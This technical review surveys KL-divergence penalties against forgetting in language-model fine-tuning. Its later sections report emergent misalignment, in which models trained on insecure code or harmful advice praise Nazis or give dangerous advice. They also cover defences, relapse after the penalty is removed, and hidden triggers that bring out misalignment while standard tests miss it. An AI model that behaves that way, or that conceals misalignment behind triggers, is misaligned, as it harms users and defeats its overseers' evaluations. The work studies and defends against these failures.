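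The direction of the KL still affects how much the old behaviour is disturbed while the model learns. When the two curves overlap, the reverse KL can distort the old one only to the extent that samples from one behaviour could be mistaken for samples from the other. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan bound this distortion by a quantity that equals e^(−δ²/8) for curves of the same shape, where δ is the distance between their centres in standard deviations. This quantity is 0.14 at a distance of 4 and 0.0003 at a distance of 8. New tasks that look nothing like the old ones should therefore disturb the old behaviour very little, at least if the model represents each behaviour with separate parameters. Real networks share most of their weights between behaviours, so the result may not carry over to them.

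An anchor penalty adds the old behaviour to the objective. Suppose the new data contain only the new behaviour, the reference model shows only the old one, and both apply to the same prompt. By the earlier formula for a training-input penalty, a forward KL penalty of weight λ then leaves the old behaviour a share of λ/(1 + λ), the same share as replay with that fraction of old examples in the training data. A reverse KL penalty would be infinite for any share of new behaviour, because the reference model never shows it. A real reference model gives every token some probability, so the penalty would be finite, but it could still be large enough to block learning when the new task requires answers that the reference model would almost never give.

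## How much forgetting the penalty prevents, and at what cost

A model that never changes forgets nothing, so a useful experiment measures both what the model keeps and what it learns. Most of the evidence on ordinary fine-tuning comes from four studies, which compute the penalty on quite different text:

| Study | Penalty | Text on which the models are compared | Model sizes (weights) |
|---|---|---|---|
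| Marek and colleagues | Anchor, forward KL | General text, real or generated | 2 million to 1 billion |
| Li and colleagues | Anchor, forward KL | Prompts from earlier tasks, with generated answers | 0.2 to 4 billion |
| Riemer and colleagues | Training-input, reverse KL | The new task's examples | 1.5 to 14 billion |
| *Dataset Construction for Training LLM to Learn Analog Circuit Knowledge* | Training-input, reverse KL | The new task's examples | 7 and 32 billion |

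### Anchoring on general text

Marek and colleagues trained a model with 205 million weights on 30 billion tokens of educational web pages. They then fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematical text, making several passes and stopping when the loss on unseen mathematics began to rise. They measured forgetting by the loss on the original kind of web page. They set λ to 10 and used a low learning rate to keep forgetting small with every method.

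With plain fine-tuning, the model learned the mathematics well but became worse at predicting the web pages. With LoRA it learned less and forgot more, so training fewer weights did not reduce forgetting. The anchor penalty led to the least forgetting, whether the anchor text came from the original pages or from the model itself. Ordinary training on the same replayed text caused only slightly more. This is the easiest case for an anchor penalty, because the anchor text and the test of forgetting have the same source.

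In the harder Verilog experiment, Marek and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on about 200,000 written descriptions of circuits paired with the matching code. They measured learning by how accurately the model predicted the next token of unseen examples, and forgetting by its average accuracy on three multiple-choice tests of science and general knowledge. Plain fine-tuning raised next-token accuracy but lowered test accuracy. The anchor penalty prevented nearly all of that loss, and it worked equally well with text that Llama had generated unprompted and with OLMo's training text. Neither kind of text consists mainly of exam questions, so penalising divergence on general text can also protect a model's accuracy on such questions.

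The three tests leave out many of the skills Llama needs as an assistant, such as following instructions. Llama's unprompted text looks like web pages and code rather than conversation, so it may not protect those skills as well. Other models may differ. Bansal and Sanghavi report that unprompted text from a reasoning model often contains "Wait", which such models use when they reconsider a step, so that text does reflect some habits from later training.

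A short calculation shows why ordinary training on the same OLMo text made forgetting worse. Let r be the true distribution of the next token in the OLMo text. The average loss in ordinary training on that text is

H(r) + KL(r‖q)

where H(r), the entropy of r, does not depend on the model. This loss is smallest when q = r. The anchor penalty, KL(p‖q), is smallest when q = p, whatever the text.

Suppose the reference model gives "No" a probability of 0.9 at a point where the OLMo text continues with "No" only 60% of the time. Ordinary training starts with an average gradient of 0.3 on the logit of "No" and lowers the probability of "No", while the penalty starts with a gradient of zero. If the reference model generated the text by sampling, the text continues with "No" as often, on average, as the model predicts, so ordinary training and the penalty have the same target. This fits the results,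 in which the source of the text mattered a great deal for ordinary training but hardly at all for the penalty.

### Limits set by capacity and learning rate

No penalty can add capacity to a model that is already full. *How much can language models memorize?* estimates that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, a model with 6 million weights can hold about 2.7 megabytes, and one with 8 billion weights about 3.6 gigabytes.

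Marek and colleagues tested this limit by training small English-language models on Spanish. In the heavily trained model with 6 million weights described earlier, changing λ only traded performance in one language for performance in the other. A model of the same size that had been trained on 20 tokens per weight, instead of 17,000, could improve at Spanish under the penalty without getting worse at English.

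They then tried many values of λ, stopping each run when the model reached a fixed target loss on Spanish or had gone through the data 100 times. Every model reached the target with a weak penalty but forgot a lot of English. With a strong penalty, only models with spare capacity reached it, and they forgot much less. Among models that had the same loss before fine-tuning, the larger ones forgot less.

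A similar experiment on mathematics measured forgetting as lost pretraining. A score of 90% means that the fine-tuned model predicts the old text only as well as if it had been pretrained on 10% fewer tokens. Larger models again forgot less, but a penalty with λ = 10 reduced forgetting much more than larger size did.

Most of these models had 46 million weights or fewer, and Marek and colleagues inferred their spare capacity from size and loss instead of measuring it. The limit may still matter for small commercial models. Reaching a given loss with the least training compute takes about 7 to 20 training tokens per weight, but developers use as many as 60,000 for models that are meant to be cheap to run. Such a model may have little spare capacity, and a penalty strong enough to protect its old abilities could then prevent it from learning the new task.

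Lower learning rates also reduced forgetting, both with the penalty and without it, when Marek and colleagues fine-tuned models with 6 million weights to the same loss on Spanish. But halving the learning rate roughly doubled the number of steps, and below a certain rate forgetting stopped decreasing. Replay allowed a high learning rate without the usual forgetting, so training took much less time. A KL penalty would save less time, because the timed runs used ordinary training on mixed batches of English and Spanish, which needs no reference model during the updates.

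### Penalising changes on the new task's own inputs

Riemer and colleagues used LoRA and a training-input penalty, and their models started with much more general ability. The Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion weights averaged 68.3 on six general benchmarks before fine-tuning. After plain fine-tuning on 1,000 examples of a single writing task, such as simplifying a text or writing a headline, it averaged 47.4, slightly below the 48.1 of the model with 1.5 billion weights before any fine-tuning.

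Larger models forgot more in these experiments, the opposite of what Marek and colleagues found. The average fall was 9.3 points for models with 1.5 billion weights, 14.4 for 3 billion, 17.1 for 7 billion and 20.9 for 14 billion. The designs of the experiments may explain some of the difference. Marek and colleagues compared models that had reached the same loss on the new task, while Riemer and colleagues trained every size at one learning rate, chosen in trial runs on the 3-billion-weight model. That rate may have been too high for the larger models.

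In the earlier comparison of λ values, 0.01 protected general ability much better than 0.001 but reduced new learning. Some of the protection at 0.01 may therefore come from learning less. A lower learning rate or fewer steps might have had a similar effect, but the study did not test either as an alternative to the penalty. Learning less cannot explain the result at 0.001, where models of all four sizes gained slightly more on the new task than they did without the penalty. All the gains are small, however, and the models already averaged about 81 out of 100 on the similarity score before training.

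Riemer and colleagues then mixed in passages from an open collection of web text, which the model learned to predict in the ordinary way. The table shows averages over all models and tasks, in points:

| Web passages per new example | Fall, no penalty | Fall, λ = 0.001 | Gain, λ = 0.001 | Fall, λ = 0.01 | Gain, λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.4 | 8.4 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 5.4 | 2.8 | 2.6 | −0.1 | 1.5 |
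| 3 | 4.6 | 2.0 | 2.7 | −0.1 | 1.7 |

With three replayed passages per example and λ = 0.001, the fall was less than a seventh of that in plain fine-tuning, and the models learned the new tasks just as well. The passages alone left 30% of the plain fine-tuning fall, and the penalty alone left 55%. If the two worked independently, together they would leave about 16%, or 2.5 points. The actual fall was 2.0 points, so the penalty and the passages did not merely duplicate each other's effect.

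Using three passages per example multiplies training compute by about four, not counting the reference model's forward pass. Using one passage doubles the compute and still cuts the fall to 2.8 points. Seven passages did no better than three.

These results conflict with the Verilog experiment, in which ordinary training on another model's data increased forgetting. The Qwen models may have trained too briefly to learn much of what was peculiar to the web text, since they saw only 1,000 new examples and Llama saw 200 times as many. Plain fine-tuning also damaged the Qwen models so badly that even an imperfect substitute for their old data could help. Neither study tested these explanations.

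The two groups also disagree about replaying text generated by the model itself. Riemer and colleagues could not make this text varied enough to help much, but Marek and colleagues found that it worked as well as real text. Marek and colleagues sampled it without a prompt and at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and this may have given them more variety.

### Anchoring on prompts from earlier tasks

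Li and colleagues tested the anchor penalty on models that learn several tasks in turn, using the model from the end of the previous task as the reference. They tested Qwen3 models and a masked diffusion model with 219 million weights, which generates text by filling in hidden tokens instead of writing from left to right. For the diffusion model, the penalty compares its predictions for the hidden tokens with the reference model's. The chain rule argument for whole answers does not cover this version of the penalty.

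The diffusion model learned 16 facts in four tasks of four facts each, and the researchers tested it on differently worded prompts. After the last task, the average loss over all four tasks was 2.93 without the penalty and 1.11 with it. With the tasks in reverse order, the losses were 2.17 and 0.89. Training on all the tasks together, which requires keeping all the old data, gave 0.81. The penalty did not hold back new learning here, since the loss on the last task was lower with it in both orders.

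#### Soft targets against replay

Li and colleagues compared soft and hard targets on the same generated answers, in a series of two tasks. The final average loss was 0.237 with soft targets and 0.291 with hard ones, and soft targets did better in each of the three runs. The loss on the old task rose by 0.085 with hard targets and did not rise with soft ones.

The advantage was less clear in the four-task series, where each method generated answers from its own changing model. With the tasks in their original order, the final loss was 1.11 with the penalty, 1.32 with hard replay and 1.14 with replay of the real old answers. The standard error for the penalty was 0.37, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

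Forgetting is a poor measure on its own, as the results for the reverse task order show. The loss on earlier tasks rose by only 0.07 with replay of real answers, compared with 0.51 with the penalty. But the model that replayed real answers learned the last task much less well, with a loss of 2.13 compared with 0.74 with the penalty. Averaged over all four tasks, the loss was lower with the penalty, at 0.89 compared with 1.10 with replay.

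#### The number of prompts

More anchor prompts did not always help. In a single run, the final average loss was 0.89 with 64 prompts per old task and 1.43 with 120. With the tasks in reverse order, the losses were 0.46 and 0.76. Li and colleagues kept the number of updates fixed and drew four stored answers per update, so during the fourth task the program returned to each prompt about 21 times with 64 prompts per task, but only about 11 times with 120. A larger set represents the old task better, but the penalty acts on each prompt less often unless the developer also adds computation.

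#### Larger models and more varied tasks

The results on Qwen3 varied with model size. On the same 16 facts, the penalty lowered the final loss by 0.90 (standard error 0.30) in the model with 0.6 billion weights and by 0.13 (standard error 0.17) in the model with 1.7 billion, so it may not have helped the larger model. When the smaller model learned to answer questions, summarise and write creatively, its final loss was 3.96 without protection, 3.97 with hard replay and 3.59 with the penalty.

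The most varied test was TRACE, a series of eight tasks that includes judging opinions in Chinese, completing Python code and simplifying German news. Li and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights and used only 50 stored prompts in total for the penalty. The table's second column gives the average final score across all eight tasks. The third gives the average change in score on the first seven tasks, measured from when the model had just learned each one to the end of the series.

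| Method | Final score | Change on earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 59.7 | −7.2 |
| Replay of 50 old examples | 62.6 | −4.1 |
| Replay of the model's best new answers to old prompts | 62.7 | −4.1 |
| Anchor penalty | 64.5 | −1.8 |

The penalty prevented about three quarters of the forgetting. Its lead over the replay methods is less certain, because each method had only three runs and the penalty's final score had a standard deviation of 1.75 between runs. TRACE measures only what the model learned during the series of tasks, not whether the penalty preserved abilities that Qwen3 had before the first task. The stored prompts also came only from the series.

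### Keeping the format but losing the answers

Li and colleagues also tested generated answers on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. They trained Qwen3 models to write a solution followed by four hash signs and the final number. They then trained the models to summarise and to write creatively, with 64 anchor prompts for each earlier task. The table shows the percentage of 1,319 test problems with a correct final number, and the percentage of answers that still contained the hash signs.

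| Model size (weights) | Correct after learning | Correct at the end, no penalty | Correct at the end, penalty | Marker, no penalty | Marker, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 26.3 | 10.1 | 10.8 | 0.4 | 88.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 46.2 | 30.4 | 24.0 | 0.3 | 89.4 |
| 4 billion | 75.8 | 8.4 | 74.3 | 0.0 | 98.4 |

The penalty preserved the format at every model size, but it preserved correct answers only in the largest model. In the smallest model, the difference in correct answers with and without the penalty was too small to distinguish from zero. In one run at that size, the model trained with the penalty solved 73 problems that the model trained without it had forgotten, but failed 42 that the other model still solved. The middle model was less accurate with the penalty in all three runs.

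The apparently complete success with 4 billion weights comes from an older experiment that Li and colleagues did not repeat. They warn that it is not evidence that the gain would persist when all the weights are trainable, as they were in the two smaller models. The table therefore does not show that a larger model solves the problem.

The format is much easier to protect than the arithmetic. The marker comes before the final number in every correctly formatted answer, so almost any anchor prompt can teach the model to keep it. The correct numbers differ from problem to problem, so to preserve them on a new problem, the penalty has to preserve the method of calculation, and 64 problems may not be enough for that.

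Small errors also accumulate over a solution. Suppose a solution contains ten tokens that all have to be right. If the model gets each one right 99% of the time, it solves 90% of such problems, but at 95% per token it solves only 60%. The penalty gives these tokens no special weight, because it averages the divergence over the whole answer.

At 1.7 billion weights, a model that matched the reference on every problem would get 46.2% right, so the reference model's own mistakes cannot explain the result. The penalised model must have moved away from the reference on problems outside the anchor set, in a way that lowered its accuracy more than plain fine-tuning did.

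One possible cause is that the program reused each of the 64 mathematics prompts at least 15 times on average while the model was learning to summarise. The model could have learned to reproduce the old distributions on those prompts while its weights changed in ways that harmed its performance on other problems. This would be a large-scale version of the two-weight example, in which holding the output for one prompt fixed doubled the change for another.

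The scoring may also have helped the unprotected model. If an answer had no marker, the scoring program took the last number in it, so a model could drop the format and solve the problem in a different style without losing marks. Li and colleagues did not test either explanation. A simple check would be to measure the divergence on mathematics problems outside the anchor set. If it was large, the problem would be the choice or number of anchors, whereas a small divergence would mean that the average is a poor measure of this ability even on representative problems.

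### When the penalty improves the new task

In the study of analog circuits, the penalty's main measured benefit was better performance on the new task. *Dataset Construction for Training LLM to Learn Analog Circuit Knowledge* describes using a reasoning model to turn 20 textbooks into about 15,000 questions with worked answers. The researchers fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion weights on these and 20,000 general reasoning examples, then tested it on 1,181 multiple-choice questions about circuits. The model scored 68.9% before fine-tuning, 81.9% after plain fine-tuning, and 84.6% after fine-tuning with a training-input penalty at λ = 0.1. The penalty also helped in two repetitions with different random seeds, and its average gain over plain fine-tuning across the three runs was 2.5 points.

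The effect was far larger in a model with 7 billion weights:

| λ | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 55.6 |
| 0.01 | 60.8 |
| 0.05 | 77.3 |
| 0.1 | 79.9 |
| 0.2 | 78.0 |
| 0.5 | 76.6 |

These are single runs, and the 32-billion-weight model's scores varied by about a point or more between seeds, so the exact peak at 0.1 means little. But every value from 0.05 upwards beat plain fine-tuning by more than 20 points. In this experiment, a fairly strong penalty did not limit new learning the way it did for Riemer and colleagues. The new answers were explanations in ordinary technical English, and the model probably already gave most of their tokens a high probability, so the penalty would conflict with the new task at only a few positions.

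The researchers attribute the higher score to less overfitting to a small dataset as well as less forgetting. They did not measure general abilities with and without the penalty, so their results don't show how much each contributed. If overfitting was the main problem, the penalty could have raised the score without preserving any old ability that the test required.

The penalty barely reduced forgetting in QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning. It scored 80.8% before training, 74.3% after plain fine-tuning and 74.5% with the penalty. The paper suggests that such training leaves a model unusually sensitive to further changes in its weights. But the researchers had chosen λ on the 7-billion-parameter model, and QwQ may have needed a larger value.

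The study also reports how much memory the penalty required. Software that splits a model across several processors could not easily handle a second, frozen model, so the researchers put a full copy of the reference model on each of eight processors. Each copy took 64 GB, and memory use peaked at 101 GB per processor.

### What the designs can show about the trade-off

The trade-off between retention and new learning is easiest to see when an experiment holds new learning constant. Marek and colleagues trained models to the same loss on Spanish and compared how much English they had forgotten. Riemer and colleagues varied λ and reported both retention and learning, so readers can compare forgetting between settings with similar learning. Li and colleagues used only λ = 1 and a fixed number of updates, so their result for arithmetic might have been different with another λ.

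An anchor penalty seems able to reduce forgetting without making the model change less on the new task, because it restrains the model only elsewhere. This would be an exception to the finding by Shenfeld and colleagues that forgetting follows the divergence on the new task. In the experiments with Spanish, models with enough capacity reached the same loss on the new task whether the penalty was weak or strong, but forgot much less when it was strong. Their divergence on Spanish was probably similar in both cases, though Marek and colleagues did not measure it.

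A penalty on training inputs leaves less room for this. In the experiments by Riemer and colleagues, the largest values of λ prevented most of the new learning, though the penalty's success at λ = 0.001 shows that the trade-off is not always strict. Its one practical advantage is that nobody has to decide in advance which old abilities to represent.

None of the four studies compares the two kinds of penalty on the same model and task. Such a comparison would need λ tuned separately for each penalty, equal compute for both, and plain fine-tuning runs at several learning rates. It would also need tests of generated answers, because the mathematics results show that a model can keep the form of an old behaviour while losing much of the ability behind it.

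## Keeping safety training through narrow fine-tuning

The penalty can also protect habits such as refusing dangerous requests. One threat to these habits is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. In the original case, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code (recounted in *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026).

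Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. It appeared late in training, when the models had nearly finished learning the narrow task.

Forgetting is probably only part of the reason narrow fine-tuning causes misalignment. If fine-tuning only erased the safety training, the model should behave like its pretrained version, which never had that training. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared fine-tuned models with their pretrained versions question by question, mostly using Qwen models with 32 billion weights. The correlation between their harmlessness scores averaged about 0.3, and their typical scores usually differed. A penalty for diverging from the safe model could still help, because it discourages new behaviour as well as the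 loss of old behaviour.

### Five defences against the spread

*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion weights, fine-tuned on 5,400 examples of insecure code or of harmful legal, medical or security advice. The researchers then asked the models 24 open-ended questions outside these fields. An AI judge scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

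The researchers also measured how often the models gave bad answers within the field they had trained on. The researchers wanted this rate to be high, because a good defence should keep bad answers from spreading to other fields without stopping the models from learning from the customer's data.

They compared five defences:

- a training-input KL penalty toward the original model
- a penalty on changes in the model's internal activations
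- preventive steering, which adds an "evil" direction to the activations during training, so that the weights need not move that way to fit the data
- inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that it is an evil assistant and leaves this instruction out afterwards
- interleaving, which mixes ordinary instruction-following examples into the training data

The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers from the 7-billion-weight model, with λ = 0.1 for the KL penalty.

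| Training data | Other topics, no defence | Other topics, KL | Same field, no defence | Same field, KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 51.6 | 25.7 |
| Legal advice | 25.3 | 2.2 | 22.7 | 8.7 |
| Medical advice | 19.8 | 1.6 | 51.7 | 35.8 |
| Security advice | 26.3 | 2.0 | 16.8 | 6.6 |

The penalty prevented 90–92% of the misaligned answers on other topics and made incoherent answers much rarer. But it suppressed 31–62% of the behaviour the fine-tuning data were meant to teach. In the larger model, it prevented at least 86% of the misaligned answers on other topics.

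The best defence overall was a form of interleaving. Kaczér and colleagues selected examples to which the safe model assigned much higher probability than deliberately misaligned models did, and removed refusals from the selection. Adding 5% of such data reduced misaligned answers on other topics to between 0.3% and 1.5%, and the model showed the trained behaviour about as often as with no defence. The penalty on activations had almost no effect.

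Each figure comes from a single run, and the exact rates depend on the judge. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that scoring the same answers with a different judge or threshold shifts the rates substantially. When Kaczér and colleagues repeated some of the scoring with a stronger judge, the scores changed but the ranking of the defences stayed the same.

#### Why a penalty on medical examples affects other topics

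The results for different values of λ show that the penalty does more than slow all learning equally. These are the percentages of misaligned answers after training on harmful medical advice:

| λ | Other topics | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.8 | 51.7 |
| 0.01 | 15.4 | 53.4 |
| 0.03 | 10.3 | 52.5 |
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 35.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.0 | 6.6 |
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

At λ = 0.03, the spread fell by about half and the trained behaviour stayed as common as before. This is surprising, because a model that gives bad advice only about medicine could have the same token distributions on the medical examples as one that gives bad advice about everything, and the penalty on those examples would then be the same for both.

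A possible explanation is that the penalty works like early stopping. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found that misalignment usually increased as the loss on the narrow data fell, and the penalty limits how far that loss can fall. This would fit Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, in which misalignment appeared late. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues also varied the learning-rate schedule, but found no run that fitted the data equally well with meaningfully less spread. A penalty on separate, general anchor prompts would act on the spread directly, but Kaczér and colleagues did not test one.

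#### More selective penalties

Two studies found that penalising specific internal changes interfered less with the trained behaviour than penalising the output. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) identified 20 internal features that control misalignment in a Llama model with 8 billion weights. They then penalised the model only when fine-tuning pushed these features in the harmful direction. Averaged over six fields, this reduced the spread of misalignment by 93% and the trained behaviour by only 4%. A KL penalty that preserved the same amount of trained behaviour prevented less of the spread.

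*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) reports a similar contrast for subliminal learning, in which a model trained on another model's outputs picks up traits that those outputs never mention. In a test with malicious responses, a strong KL penalty reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 29.6% to 3.6% but also reduced task accuracy from 99.9% to 87.6%. A penalty on movement along one internal direction reduced the rate of misaligned answers to 6.5% with no loss of accuracy.

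The advantage of the KL penalty is that the developer does not need to know which internal changes cause harm. Ustaomeroglu and Qu had to train a misaligned model first to find the features.

### Harmless tasks that the penalty blocks

To test whether the defences hinder legitimate training, Kaczér and colleagues created OpSwap, a set of arithmetic problems in which the symbols can change meaning. At the first changed level, plus and times swap meanings, so 4 + 2 equals 8. Plain fine-tuning raised accuracy on the three changed levels from at most 1% to between 30% and 38%. With the KL penalty, the model scored 0%, 1% and 0%, the same as before training. None of the other defences prevented the model from learning.

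The penalty was bound to conflict with this task, but λ = 0.1 should not cause complete failure. The earlier formula for the forward KL implies that the model could still give a correct token a probability of 0.91 even if the original model gave it almost none. If the code summed the KL over tokens instead of averaging it, the penalty would be far stronger, which might explain the result. OpSwap therefore shows where a training-input penalty does the most damage, but not that every useful value of λ would stop the model learning such a task.

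The penalty did not hinder learning on a more realistic task, answering questions about passages in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. Exact matches rose from zero before training to 41.6% after plain fine-tuning and 44.6% with the penalty. Although the task was new to the model, the original model may already have given the answers a reasonable probability because they appear in the passages.

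In reinforcement learning on school mathematics, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters improved less as the penalty's weight increased. It rose from 66.3% to 90.7% without a penalty, but reached only 87.7% with a weight of 0.1 and 78.3% with 0.3. With a weight of 1, it ended at 61.3%, below its starting point.

### Drift after ordinary fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also change a model's safety behaviour. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* measures 15 kinds of behaviour in models fine-tuned on mathematics or programming. These behaviours include refusing harmful requests, telling the truth, agreeing with users against the evidence and accepting shutdown. Across four models, plain fine-tuning moved the scores by 4.96 points on average, with individual changes ranging from −26.0 to +18.4 points. About as many scores improved as got worse. Safety and controllability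 were among the areas that changed most.

The study then added a reverse KL penalty on the training inputs for two of the models, each with 3 billion weights. It made 112 comparisons with the original models and tested statistically whether each score had stayed within 5 points:

| Penalty weight | Average change (points) | Shifted | Within 5 points | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.68 | 32 | 33 | 47 |
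| 0.05 | 4.26 | 33 | 30 | 49 |
| 0.10 | 3.80 | 27 | 35 | 50 |
| 0.50 | 2.29 | 13 | 46 | 53 |

The largest weight halved the average change and reduced the number of clear shifts by more than half, while the smallest made little difference. These totals combine all the kinds of behaviour, and individual scores did not always return steadily toward their old values as the weight increased. The penalty also reversed some improvements. (Measured over all four models, reinforcement learning on the same tasks moved the scores by only 1.53 points on average. It included a KL penalty too, but with a weight of just 0.005.)

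Early stopping is less promising here than for emergent misalignment. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, misalignment came after most of the useful learning, but in the drift study, much of the change in behaviour had occurred by the time the model learned the task. A penalty applied from the start can limit both the misalignment and the drift.

### Prevention or suppression

The penalty might only suppress a model's tendency toward misalignment. A little further training might then bring it out, or it might still appear in response to certain prompts. Ending the penalty does not by itself make a finished model misaligned, because its weights have stopped changing.

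#### What happens when the penalty is lifted

The clearest evidence for suppression comes from *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard*, by Soligo, Turner, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026). According to Kaczér and colleagues, Soligo's team found that a KL penalty stops misalignment from spreading beyond the narrow task, but that it spreads after minimal training without the penalty. The team's explanation is that general misalignment requires a smaller change to the weights than narrow misalignment and is a more stable solution. The penalty raises the loss of the general solution, but once the penalty is removed, training again favours that solution.

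In the earlier two-weight example, lifting the penalty would change nothing, because the update (0, 2) already fits the new task exactly and leaves no gradient. Here, the relapse suggests that further training can easily move the model away from the narrow solution.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu found that when they trained for several epochs with their 20 features still penalised, the model gradually became misaligned again, apparently by using other features. Penalising newly identified features as well kept misalignment lower. A model cannot avoid a KL penalty in quite this way, because the penalty measures the model's outputs regardless of which internal features produce them. However, it measures them only on the chosen text.

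There is also evidence that a temporary penalty can have a lasting effect. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) asked a model to favour a particular animal while writing solutions to mathematics problems. They removed solutions that mentioned the animal, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. They applied a forward KL penalty at full strength for the first of three epochs and gradually reduced it to zero over the other two.

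Across five models, plain fine-tuning raised the average probability of naming the chosen animal by 3.3 percentage points, compared with 0.9 points with the penalty. Mathematics scores rose by 23.0 points without the penalty and 22.2 points with it. In a further test on three of the models, switching the penalty off after the first epoch gave a better trade-off between learning the task and avoiding the trait than a constant penalty, while applying it only in the last epoch gave a worse one.

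This is weaker evidence for prevention than it first appears. The reported probabilities are averages over all of training, including the period when the penalty was active. The traits were also mostly harmless preferences, and the training text never mentioned them. Once the model had learned the mathematics, the data may have done little to push it toward preferring the animal. By contrast, every example of harmful medical advice pushes the model toward bad behaviour. And if misalignment appears late, as Schreiber and Goldstein found, a penalty that fades early may be gone by then.

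In the experiments in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to cure misalignment almost immediately, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. A quick relapse or recovery may therefore depend as much on the training text as on the model. After correcting for length, the researchers could make the models misaligned and aligned again repeatedly, which is a reason for caution about any claim that either state is permanent.

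#### Whether some prompts still bring it out

Dubiński and colleagues show that a defence can hide misalignment from standard tests. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish recipes with poisonous ingredients. When a user complained of being bored, none of the model's answers were misaligned, but when the user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% were. In another experiment, they mixed insecure code with harmless conversations. With 20% insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time under ordinary conditions, but 22.3% when told to format them as Python strings.

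Later training on harmless data removed much more of the effect, though not all of it. After a model trained only on insecure code was further trained on 10,000 harmless conversations, the rate was 0.1% under ordinary conditions and 0.4% with the coding instruction.

Dubiński and colleagues did not test a KL penalty, but their results suggest that its effect would depend on the text it is applied to. An anchor penalty on general conversations resembles mixing in harmless data, since both keep ordinary answers stable but don't directly constrain answers to prompts that resemble the bad examples. It could therefore leave the same kind of hidden trigger. A penalty on the training inputs does act on those prompts, so it might leave weaker triggers, but the model would also learn less of the narrow behaviour. The 24 general questions that Kaczér and colleagues used are not enough to test this,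 because a fair test would also need general questions with legal, medical or security details added.

The drift study offers some evidence that a penalty preserves a model's internal representations as well as its visible answers. For each of several concepts, such as refusal, it measures the distance between the model's activations on two contrasting groups of examples. In one model trained on mathematics, the distance for refusal was 87% of its original size with a penalty weight of 0.05, and 92% with larger weights. This small improvement suggests that the penalty protected part of the internal distinction on which refusals depend.

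For emergent misalignment, the evidence favours suppression, mainly because of the relapse that Soligo and colleagues found. A company that offers fine-tuning on its own servers can respond by applying the penalty in every training run. But if it releases the weights, anyone can continue the training without the penalty.

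## When the anchor prompts are unrepresentative

If the anchor prompts do not test an old ability, the current model can lose that ability while the penalty stays close to zero. The coverage error is the part of the model's change that does not show up on the anchor prompts.

### A limit on the change elsewhere

Li and colleagues derive an upper limit on the average change over all old prompts. For a prompt c, let Δ(c) be the total variation distance between the reference model's answers and the current model's. This is the largest change in the frequency of any behaviour on that prompt, and it lies between 0 and 1. The derivation makes four assumptions:

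- Some measure d(c, c′) gives the distance between any two prompts.
- The change is smooth, so that Δ(c) and Δ(c′) differ by at most L × d(c, c′), where L is a constant.
- Each old prompt c belongs to one anchor, a(c). Choosing the nearest anchor gives the tightest limit.
- Each anchor a_j counts in proportion to ρ_j, the share of old prompts that belong to it.

By the smoothness assumption, the change on any prompt is at most the change on its anchor plus L times the distance between them:

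Δ(c) ≤ Δ(a(c)) + L d(c, a(c))

Averaging both sides over all old prompts gives the coverage bound:

average of Δ(c) ≤ Σ_j ρ_j Δ(a_j) + L × average of d(c, a(c))

The penalty limits the sum over anchors, because Pinsker's inequality bounds each Δ(a_j) in terms of the KL divergence on that anchor. It doesn't affect the distance term. Suppose training reduces the average change on the anchors to 0.03, the average distance is 0.1 and L is 1. The bound is then 0.13, and matching the reference model perfectly on every anchor would only lower it to 0.10.

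Adding anchors shortens the typical distance from a prompt to its nearest anchor, but slowly if prompts vary in many ways. In a space with k dimensions, halving that distance takes about 2^k times as many anchors, or about 1,000 times as many with ten dimensions.

If the training program weights the anchors wrongly, the limit needs a third term, the total variation distance between the true weights and the ones used. Suppose 90% of old prompts are everyday questions and 10% are about code, but the anchors are split evenly. The third term is then 0.4, but the actual error can be much smaller. If the change is 0.10 on questions and 0.02 on code, the evenly weighted average is 0.06 and the true average is 0.092, a difference of 0.032. A developer who knows the true shares can remove this error by reweighting the results.

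#### When a few words switch the behaviour

Smoothness is the hardest assumption to justify. L describes the model after training, so nobody knows it in advance, and the penalty can increase it. In the earlier two-weight example, holding one prompt's output fixed doubled the change on another, which increased the difference between the two changes.

The assumption is of little use when a few words in a prompt switch a behaviour on or off. Suppose two prompts differ by one short phrase and are 0.05 apart. If the model's behaviour has changed by 0.6 on one and not at all on the other, L must be at least 12. With an average distance of 0.1, the distance term is then at least 1.2. No change can exceed 1, so the bound gives no information.

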